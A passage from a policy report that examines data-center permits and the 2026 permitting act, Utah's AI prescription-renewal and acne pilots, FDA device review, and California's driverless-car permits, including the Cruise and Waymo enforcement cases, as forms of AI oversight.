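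Whether a refusal reduces the country's total computing power also depends on the supply of equipment such as transformers. Suppose there are only enough transformers for ten data centers, and developers have proposed twelve. If two towns refuse, the transformers go to the other ten and total capacity stays the same. If there are enough transformers for all twelve, the refusals reduce capacity, at least until the two developers find other sites. If a 300-megawatt data center opens two years late in another county, the country loses 600 megawatt-years of computing capacity, and nothing after that.

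There is evidence that some data center construction moves elsewhere and some is lost. Tract found another site within months. The developer DC Blox withdrew a proposal near Richmond, Virginia, for up to 195,000 square feet, then proposed 65,000 square feet on a part of the same land that needed no rezoning. That site lost two-thirds of its planned space, although DC Blox may have built the rest elsewhere. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026. Developers may be leaving the place with the most organized opposition, or they may just have followed the available power.

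The property company CBRE put data center vacancy in the main American markets at 1.4%. With so little spare space, a company that loses a site cannot easily rent an equivalent one, so delays probably reduce computing power somewhat in the short run. CBRE also found that local approvals had become a constraint, alongside power and fiber.

Overall growth is still very fast. CBRE reported record construction in August 2026. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide of more than 100 megawatts each in the first half of the year, and described their number and planned power as still at historic levels despite growing opposition. Permits are probably slowing the growth of computing power somewhat, and are certainly changing where it happens. The slowdown is hard to measure more exactly because a count of blocked projects doesn't include what the same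 developers went on to build elsewhere.

### The 2026 permitting act

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which had passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176. The act mostly concerns energy projects, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

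The act sets deadlines for nearly every stage of a NEPA review and speeds up the choice of lead agency. It also penalizes officials for missing those deadlines, which seems to be new. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a missed deadline can lead to staff time being reallocated. If the delay continues past a certain point, the head of a "key" permitting agency may not travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. An agency can escape these penalties by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that something like a natural disaster or a long government shutdown caused the delay. A shortage of staff or money does not count. The penalties put pressure on officials but do not lead to automatic approval of the project, unlike the 60-day rule in the thalidomide case.

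The act also gives developers more protection against lawsuits. Opponents usually have six years to challenge a federal agency's decision, but Congress had been moving toward a far shorter limit. The SPEED Act, an earlier House bill, set a 150-day deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects*. A short limit matters more for data centers than for most buildings because developers often use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies, so residents may not know what is coming. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* made this point about the Protect American AI Act, a separate bill that would have exempted data centers from environmental review and given opponents 90 days to sue. A House committee shelved that bill within hours of receiving a protest letter from more than 130 organizations.

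Under the act, large data centers must now pay for the grid upgrades they need and may not pass the cost on to households. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said developers would also have to arrange new power and provide capital up front (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who prefers a tax to paperwork, might like this part of the act. Unlike a queue, which slows every project, a charge slows only those that aren't worth their cost to the grid.

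Supporters expect the act to speed up pipelines and the transmission lines that wind and solar farms need. They also like that the act makes it harder for a new administration to cancel a permit its predecessor granted. The White House predicts $1.5 trillion in energy investment. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who helped write the act, said it would end data center "free-loading."

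Opponents think the act's harms outweigh its benefits. Oil & Gas Watch reports that it weakens NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, and lets energy companies sue the government for damages over some permit denials. *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices* (Gumm, 2026) reports that more than 120 legal scholars asked the House to amend the act heavily or vote it down. *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026) describes how two Oregon senators held up a key vote in an unsuccessful effort to keep data centers off public lands. The promised savings also look small. The research firm Rhodium Group projects $50 to $78 a year per household by 2040.

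The Federation of American Scientists doubts that the deadlines will speed up projects as much as people expect, because NEPA covers only a fraction of projects and agencies need enough staff to do the reviews. It wants Congress to authorize and provide the money to rebuild that capacity. This seems right, at least where agencies have too few staff for the number of applications. An understaffed office that has to meet a deadline can write a thinner review, take people off other reviews or give more of the work to AI. A thin review may also be easier to challenge in court, which would bring back some of the delay that Congress wanted to remove.

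The act mainly helps data centers get power sooner and leaves most local decisions alone. Liu and colleagues quote Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Justin Teresi as saying that "a host of permitting and zoning decisions remain entrenched with state and local governments." Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers. A developer may therefore get its transmission line sooner but still be unable to find a place to build.

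### A check on buildings

These permits do well on one of the five conditions for oversight, the power to refuse. A county can reject a data center outright, whereas NHTSA could not require Zoox to make its automated driver safer. The threat of refusal also wins concessions. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, speaks of an "effective social veto" and expects developers to offer benefits that residents can see, such as paved roads or a new school. Amazon has stopped asking for nondisclosure agreements about pending projects. These concessions help the towns but don't make AI models safer.

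Permit reviews do not assess whether AI models are dangerous. An air regulator can measure a turbine's emissions, and a planning board can ask how loud the fans will be, but neither has the authority or expertise to assess whether a model could help somebody design a weapon. Even if they did, there would often be no model to examine, because a company may apply years before it trains the models that will run in the building. Permit decisions therefore come well before any harm from those models, but too early for anyone to learn much about that harm.

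Building, power and environmental permits are a poorly targeted check on advanced AI. A data center for streaming video may need the same permits as one for training a frontier model, while a company that trains a more dangerous model in a building it already has needs no new zoning decision. A company with money can also avoid permits fairly easily by trying the next county, building abroad or, as xAI did in Memphis, running gas turbines before getting an air permit for them.

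In the previous section's worked example, *q* is the chance that the delay reveals a harmful model. For these reviews, *q* is close to zero, so any safety benefit would have to come from what other people do during the delay.

### Slowing AI on purpose

Some people want to slow AI down by restricting data centers. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new ones, partly to give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. Some labor groups opposed the 2026 act because they feared AI would take jobs, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Improve the News' *Study*, a digest of rival opinions, includes the view that these local fights are "where real democratic governance of AI is happening."

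Most opponents of data centers have aims other than slowing AI. Data Center Watch found that they mainly cited utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. *Stop BAAJA*, from the campaign site No Dirty Data Center Deal, attacks AI as "greedy for energy, water, and land." Filmmaker Adam McKay and Philip Eubanks, who runs the Climate Emergency Fund, have urged donors to support local groups, and BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* says the fund has put half its money into these groups. People who want to slow AI cannot count on a town that objects to noise, because it may drop its objection if the developer offers quieter fans.

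There is a serious argument for deliberately using permits to slow AI. Frontier models need enormous computing power, and a data center is much easier to find and stop than software. If safety research or legislation is behind, slower growth in computing power could give it time to catch up, the benefit Koh and Sanguanmoo describe. This approach also requires no agreement about which models are dangerous.

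One objection to using permit delays to slow AI is that they are very indiscriminate. A zoning board has no way to single out frontier models, which is what Mowshowitz would do. A general shortage of computing power could hit hospitals and small companies harder than the leading AI developers, who can outbid them for what remains. Another objection is that foreign rivals would keep building, which weakens the case for delay, as it did in the worked example.

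Ordinary permits are also a legally risky way to slow AI, because a planning board generally has to justify a refusal on land-use grounds. A board that rejected a data center because its members feared superintelligence would invite a lawsuit. A legislature has more freedom. New York could impose its moratorium openly, and it or another state could tie the end of a pause to safety rules for the models themselves. But a pause on construction would leave existing data centers running, including the ones that companies used to train today's frontier models.

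## Do medical approval and licensing hold back clinical AI?

Medical regulators can control AI more directly than a county ruling on a data center does, because the law covers both medical products and the people who use them on patients. In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses or treats people. Each state also licenses the people who may diagnose and prescribe, so a company whose software does a doctor's work may be practicing medicine without a license.

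### What the FDA reviews

The FDA has three main routes for bringing a medical device to market. Most makers take the 510(k) route, showing that their product is about as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, and later products can use it as their point of comparison. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, so they have usually had less testing than the term "FDA approval" suggests.

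A maker normally needs a new review before it changes a device significantly, which is awkward for software that improves every few months. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA authorize a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new review. For example, a company might retrain a stroke detector on scans from new hospitals as long as the detector still reached the agreed accuracy. The company would need a new application to make the detector look for tumors.

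Much health software never goes through FDA review. Low-risk wellness products, such as sleep trackers, are exempt. So is some software that advises health professionals, if it does not analyze medical images and the professional can check the basis for its advice. A program that lists treatment options for a doctor and cites its sources may therefore be exempt, but it would lose that exemption if it advised patients directly.

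In January 2026 the FDA began interpreting both exemptions more broadly. It now treats some wearables that estimate blood pressure as wellness products, provided their makers don't sell them for medical use. It also said it would not enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one makes medical sense.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and most of them analyze medical images. But in July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any chatbots built on large language models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). This doesn't mean the FDA has rejected any, since a company that thinks it is exempt, or hopes nobody will object, has no reason to apply.

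### Utah waives its licensing law

Doctronic runs a free chatbot that answers health questions, and it sells video visits with doctors for $39. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Utah that lets its AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the program on January 6, 2026, as the first of its kind in the country (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Legally, the program is a regulatory sandbox, in which a government waives chosen rules for a supervised trial.

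The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All parties signed it, although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but the roughly 190 drugs it can renew include antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

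Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice, although the state did not license the AI, and it relaxed some telehealth rules. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched," which is hard to reconcile with the promise about named prescribers.

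Patients keep their right to sue, but it is unclear whom they could hold responsible. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

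### How much does a doctor still check?

Published accounts of the program disagree about this. Dinsmore describes full review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also has the company checking only 10% of cases in the second phase. The signed agreement is stricter:

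| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first phase. Each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can move on, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI Office) must approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, Doctronic could have collected most of its 250 cases from people taking vitamins and blood pressure pills, then started renewing blood thinners with hardly any relevant experience.

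The number of renewals checked is still small for finding rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250, and a 29% chance of seeing none in 1,250. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If each class is its own group, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before all the groups advance, and the chance of seeing no such error falls to about 10%.

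Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in Phase 1, so a doctor was approving every renewal first, though much of the coverage described an AI that was already prescribing alone. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and the AI Office had to decide whether to extend it.

### The licensing board objects

A board of medical professionals and members of the public advises Utah on licensing. In a letter dated April 20 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The members wrote that a refill is a clinical decision because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and assess whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, a patient could keep refilling the wrong treatment for months or years. They recommended that the state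 suspend the program immediately.

The state medical board had some reason to feel slighted. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, promised to share the test results with the board, but its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news.

The state turned them down a day later. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the division's director and Zach Boyd, head of the AI Office, wrote that the program was already operating safely because doctors were still approving every renewal in advance. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes. They also noted that the board's role is advisory and, in a footnote, chided its members for acting outside a public meeting.

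The state had a good argument against suspension, because a doctor was approving each renewal and the immediate risk was not much greater than in an ordinary telehealth service. The board's objection is stronger for the later phases. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, warns that human review in such programs becomes "episodic rather than continuous."

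The complaint led to several changes. The AI Office now meets regularly with a working group from the board and shows it new proposals. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, or butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, describes an added outside evaluation and stronger requirements on health records, and includes a request for help with about 40 new proposals. The board is advisory and has no veto, but it seems to have improved the program by complaining in public, though it could do so only once the program was running.

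### What the early results show

In May the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The first or second doctor accepted 97% of the AI's recommendations.

Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would question six or seven of those, and the second doctor would clear all but about two. The AI would send the other 28 to a doctor, who would find nine of those referrals overcautious.

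The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor saw a case only if the first had doubts, so the extra review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer estimate would also require rechecking some of the renewals that the first doctor accepted. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample behind the figure was small.

A deeper problem is that agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctor doesn't prove safety, a point the American College of Physicians, which represents internists, makes about the pilot. The doctor judges the case on the information that the AI collected. If a patient taking a blood thinner forgets to mention a stomach ulcer, the doctor and the AI may agree and both be wrong. Smith raised the same worry at a meeting of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, saying that patients may leave out medical history on purpose or by accident, according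 to the published minutes.

The safety record so far is encouraging but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the AI Office thought the safeguards would mostly protect ordinary users. Doctors were approving every renewal, so the absence of serious harm is better evidence for the safety of the AI and doctor together than for that of the AI alone.

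The state had less evidence than this when it signed. Doctronic's proposal relied on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

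Doctronic may also change the system that doctors have been testing. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the system has been too cautious and the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well be sensible, but the Phase 1 results would then describe an older version. An FDA change plan would specify in advance how the company must test the new version. Doctronic's agreement with Utah provides for regular updates but sets no test that a retuned version must pass before patients use it.

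### From refills to acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah went further and let an AI start treatment. Nolla Health's app, which costs $4.99 a month, asks patients for their medical history and photographs of their face. It scores the severity of their acne and recommends one of eight topical treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The app must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne.

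In Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne, doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. They review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they go out, and then at least 10% a month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second group at about 500, which may be the running total. TechSpot's headline refers to prescribing "without direct human oversight," but that can't happen until the second phase.

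Utah seems to have learned from the first program. In the first phase of Nolla's program, the AI Office requires two independent doctors to approve each acne prescription. To leave that phase, Nolla's AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and refuse every case it should. Doctronic's agreement listed agreement rates among the things to measure but set no pass mark. In a separate pilot for psychiatric refills, Legion Health must exceed 98% in its first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would have failed these tests if officials counted in the same way.

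The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm. This time, the state consulted members of the licensing board beforehand.

Acne is a good place to experiment because a mistake with a skin cream usually causes only irritation or dryness. The AI Office says it is less willing to run a test when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. This is option-value reasoning, and it fits Gans's advice to learn from small trials. There will be pressure to move on to riskier cases. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to treat patients from age 13, and the company is exploring birth control.

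### A license for software

A sandbox waiver is temporary and covers one company. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants a permanent licensing system. Its model law would let a state license AI providers much as it licenses doctors. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the applicant would get a provisional license. The Inquirer reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI, many based on Cicero's template.

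One argument for the deadline is that doctors dominate medical boards, and a board whose members could lose work to a new competitor might delay approval indefinitely. Cicero's health policy director, Adam Meier, attributes most of the resistance to economic fears of this kind. A deadline at least forces the board to give a reason for refusing.

But 90 days looks far too short to produce the evidence a state would need. Doctronic spent more than twice that long in Phase 1 with a single narrow product. If Utah's 40 or so proposals had all arrived together under a 90-day rule, officials would have had to decide one roughly every two days. Any proposals they didn't reach in time would have received provisional licenses regardless of merit.

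Cicero's deadline is a form of deemed approval, meaning an application is approved automatically if the regulator doesn't act in time. Frances Kelsey faced a similar deadline when she reviewed thalidomide for the FDA. A state that adopts Cicero's version would need the power she had to pause the deadline when an application is incomplete, and staff who can tell what is missing from an application for medical AI.

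The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of American doctors, opposes licensing AI to practice on its own. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants the technology to assist physicians and leave them responsible for care. On Utah's program, it warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes." The AMA's members have an obvious financial interest here, as Meier says. Cicero's allies in the technology industry have one too, and neither interest is evidence of whether the AI is safe.

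Utah is considering a middle course. Slides for its licensing board outline a license modeled on a doctor's career, in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency," and the Division of Professional Licensing would handle misconduct. This is more promising than a 90-day clock, because the AI would gain independence by performing well under supervision. But it would need the FDA to take part, and the agency has signaled a hands-off approach.

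### What the wait costs patients

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting it. That would mean about 37,500 deaths a year, but Pavelle's definition of friction includes being unable to afford the drug, which AI renewals don't address. The state's own report said it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits." Some users had told the state that they liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages.

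The inconvenience to patients is easier to see. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient there who runs out of refills may face a long drive or wait. A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors is quicker but costs $35 more than an AI renewal. Utah has already reduced the problem by letting more nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others prescribe, so waiving the license for AI isn't the only way to shorten the wait.

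Some of this friction may be load-bearing, in Mowshowitz's sense. Smith says that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds their health has changed. For example, a patient comes in for more pills, and the doctor discovers a bleeding ulcer. But this benefit depends on the doctor checking for such changes. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, in which case an AI that asks about side effects and new illnesses could be more careful than the clinician.

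Much of the dispute is about how clinical AI compares with the care patients usually get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full medical record, given what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. The early results don't show whether the AI does as well as usual care, because they compare it with Doctronic's own doctors reading the AI's notes. A better test would assign some patients to the AI and others to their usual clinic, then count how many in each group were hospitalized or stopped taking their medicine.

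### What gets past both gates

Medical approval and licensing do better than a building permit on three of the five conditions for oversight. They can take effect before a patient is harmed, as in Utah's first phase. Regulators can refuse permission or impose terms, such as a shorter drug list. Somebody with medical training may also examine the relevant risk, though in Utah that scrutiny was patchy at first. In July 2026 the Inquirer described the refill program's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

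Medical approval and licensing have caught a few specific problems, including two doubtful drugs and some overcautious referrals. It is much harder to tell what they have kept off the market, because a product that a company abandons for fear of the FDA leaves no record, and nobody can tell whether it would have hurt or helped people.

The main weakness of these checks is unclear jurisdiction. The FDA traditionally leaves the practice of medicine to the states, and Utah says its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority over devices. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the software is a device that the FDA should be reviewing. If they are right, Utah's waiver does not make it legal, but that has little practical effect unless the FDA acts. Each regulator can reasonably regard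 such a product as partly the other's responsibility, so neither may review it fully.

Approval and licensing rules are also easy to avoid, because they restrict prescriptions and medical claims much more tightly than conversation. Doctronic's free chatbot, which patients could ask about their symptoms, had handled more than 14 million chats by the time the company applied to Utah for permission to renew prescriptions. The chatbot needed no waiver to operate, and Utah's agreement with the company does not cover it.

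General-purpose chatbots also give health advice, without a license. TechSpot describes a 60-year-old man who followed ChatGPT's advice to replace the salt in his diet with sodium bromide and developed bromism, a kind of poisoning that can cause psychiatric symptoms. It also reports that Google removed several AI-written answers to health searches after an investigation found inaccurate information in them. Bad publicity was the check in that case, and it came after the answers had reached the public.

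This arrangement makes some sense because a pharmacy will not fill a prescription from ChatGPT, and drugs can do harm that words alone cannot. But advice can also be dangerous, especially when it persuades someone to stop a treatment or stay home with a serious illness. Strict rules for specialized medical AI may even push people toward general chatbots, the same kind of substitution Mulligan found with unapproved treatments. If Nolla's app turns away a 16-year-old with acne, the teenager can upload the same photographs to a general chatbot that is not subject to Utah's monthly reporting requirement.

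## What do driverless-car permits and the rules on practicing law show?

California designed its driverless-car permits for self-driving software and had them issued by agencies that already regulated drivers and limousine companies. The rules on who may practice law are much older, and most states have not adapted them to chatbots. The two cases differ most in what information regulators get and when they get it.

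### California's stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates charter and limousine companies, decides whether it may carry passengers. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* sets out how the two fit together:

| Stage | DMV permit | May the company charge passengers? |
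|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Testing permit | No |
| Testing without a driver | Driverless testing permit | No |
| Public deployment | Deployment permit | Yes, with a further CPUC permit |

Carrying passengers for free during testing also requires CPUC permission.

The DMV rewrote its rules on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now drive 50,000 test miles in each testing phase before moving on. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV grants a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and a company must apply again to serve a new area.

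Meeting the mileage rule shows little about the risk of deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers cover 50,000 miles about 1,700 times, on average, for each death. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Test miles can expose clumsy driving, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

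Until 2026, California had no permit for driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds and kept them off its roads, while companies developed them in Texas (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The new rules allow them on the road after 500,000 test miles per phase. Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

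A car without standard controls also needs a federal exemption. In June 2025 NHTSA promised to decide exemption requests in months, where they had sometimes taken years. Federal law limits each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt cars a year, and Zoox's July 2026 exemption kept to that limit (Popa 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, proposed raising the limit to 90,000.

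### How long the second agency takes

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for four requests from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company:

| What Waymo asked for | Filed | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 days |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 days |
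| San José and nearby areas | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 days |
| More of the state, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 days |

By the time Waymo filed the last three, the DMV had already accepted that the cars could drive safely in the new areas. The CPUC was reviewing a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as harassment, complaints and helping blind riders find the right car. In 2026 its staff took three months to ask how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during a major disruption. The questions were sensible, but the staff could have asked them sooner.

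San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled robotaxis could block its trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. The CPUC's staff rejected the protest because road safety is the DMV's responsibility and the commission had already refused to give cities a veto. Cities therefore have much less power over robotaxis than counties have over data centers.

Part of the CPUC's process is still an unplanned check on driverless cars. Its charter rules require a 19-point inspection that covers windshield wipers, mirrors and the speedometer. Zoox's car has none of these, so the company had to ask for exemptions. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, would make such requests unnecessary.

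### What Cruise did not tell the DMV

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received California's first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022. It could run 30 cars at up to 30 miles per hour between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and had to stop in heavy rain or fog, according to TaxiPoint's *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive*. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour.

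Less than eight weeks later, on October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, and received the full video on October 13. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video at the first meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators over an unreliable internet connection, and had relied on it to show the dragging instead of mentioning it themselves.

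On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits after finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, although the DMV had no power outside California. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC, and a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

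The DMV needed no court order to take the cars off the road, because running them without a human driver was illegal unless the DMV allowed it. This is a great advantage of permits over lawsuits. But the DMV depended heavily on the company for its facts. If the other agency had not mentioned the dragging, Cruise might have kept its permits for longer.

### Waymo loses the freeways

The DMV's 2026 rules let it limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather, which is less drastic than suspension. The rules also let it collect more data. Its old disengagement reports, which count the times a safety driver had to take over, stop once a company moves from testing to deployment. They also don't show which company is safer, since the DMV says it did not design them for comparison. The new reports cover system failures, cars that get stuck, and distance driven, and they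 continue after deployment (California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026)).

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety." On November 5, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction applies to Waymo's driverless permits for both testing and deployment, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

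Waymo had already recalled its software over construction zones and reported more than a dozen such incidents to federal regulators in June (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It then went back to the freeways, and the problem recurred. To return to California freeways, it has to show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Waymo says nobody was hurt on Highway 101. It has also paused freeway rides in other states while it evaluates its performance (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

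This is probably the best example so far of a permit working as oversight of AI. The regulator identified a specific failure in the software, acted within a week, before anyone was hurt, and left the rest of the service running.

### Lives protected and lives lost to delay

Waymo says its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury. These are the company's own figures, but an earlier comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re gives them some support. It found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims are harder for a company to define in its own favor than crashes are. The results apply only to Waymo, on the roads and in the weather where it chooses to drive, so they would not justify trusting a new company's cars.

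If the figures are roughly right, delay leads to more injury crashes. Suppose an expansion would replace 100 million miles of human driving a year, and humans have four injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars would then prevent about 330 injury crashes a year. They might also prevent one death a year, if they reduce deaths by 80%, which nobody has yet shown. A 198-day wait, like the CPUC's latest, would therefore result in about 180 more injury crashes and possibly 0.5 more deaths on average.

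Now suppose that the applicant's cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers, and that without a review the DMV would take 198 days to notice and stop them. The review would then prevent about 220 injury crashes. Even if it never missed a bad fleet, it would break even only if there were a 45% chance that the applicant was that bad. That is a plausible fear about a newcomer, but it seems much too pessimistic about Waymo, whose driving the DMV had already approved. (This leaves out the effect of a terrible crash on public trust, which could delay every company.)

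The case for long waits is strongest at the first stages of a permit process and weakest when a company with a good record wants to expand. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) supports the second point. In most of its scenarios, allowing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers saves more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. But showing that a car is slightly safer requires data, and the early stages of a permit process are a good way to make companies collect it. Waymo may also have a good record partly because it had to expand in stages.

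### Why a supervised car needs no driverless permit

California defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person." Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3 and above, nobody has to watch the road constantly, at least in some conditions. Level 2 systems, called driver assistance, need no driverless permit because the law treats the human as the driver.

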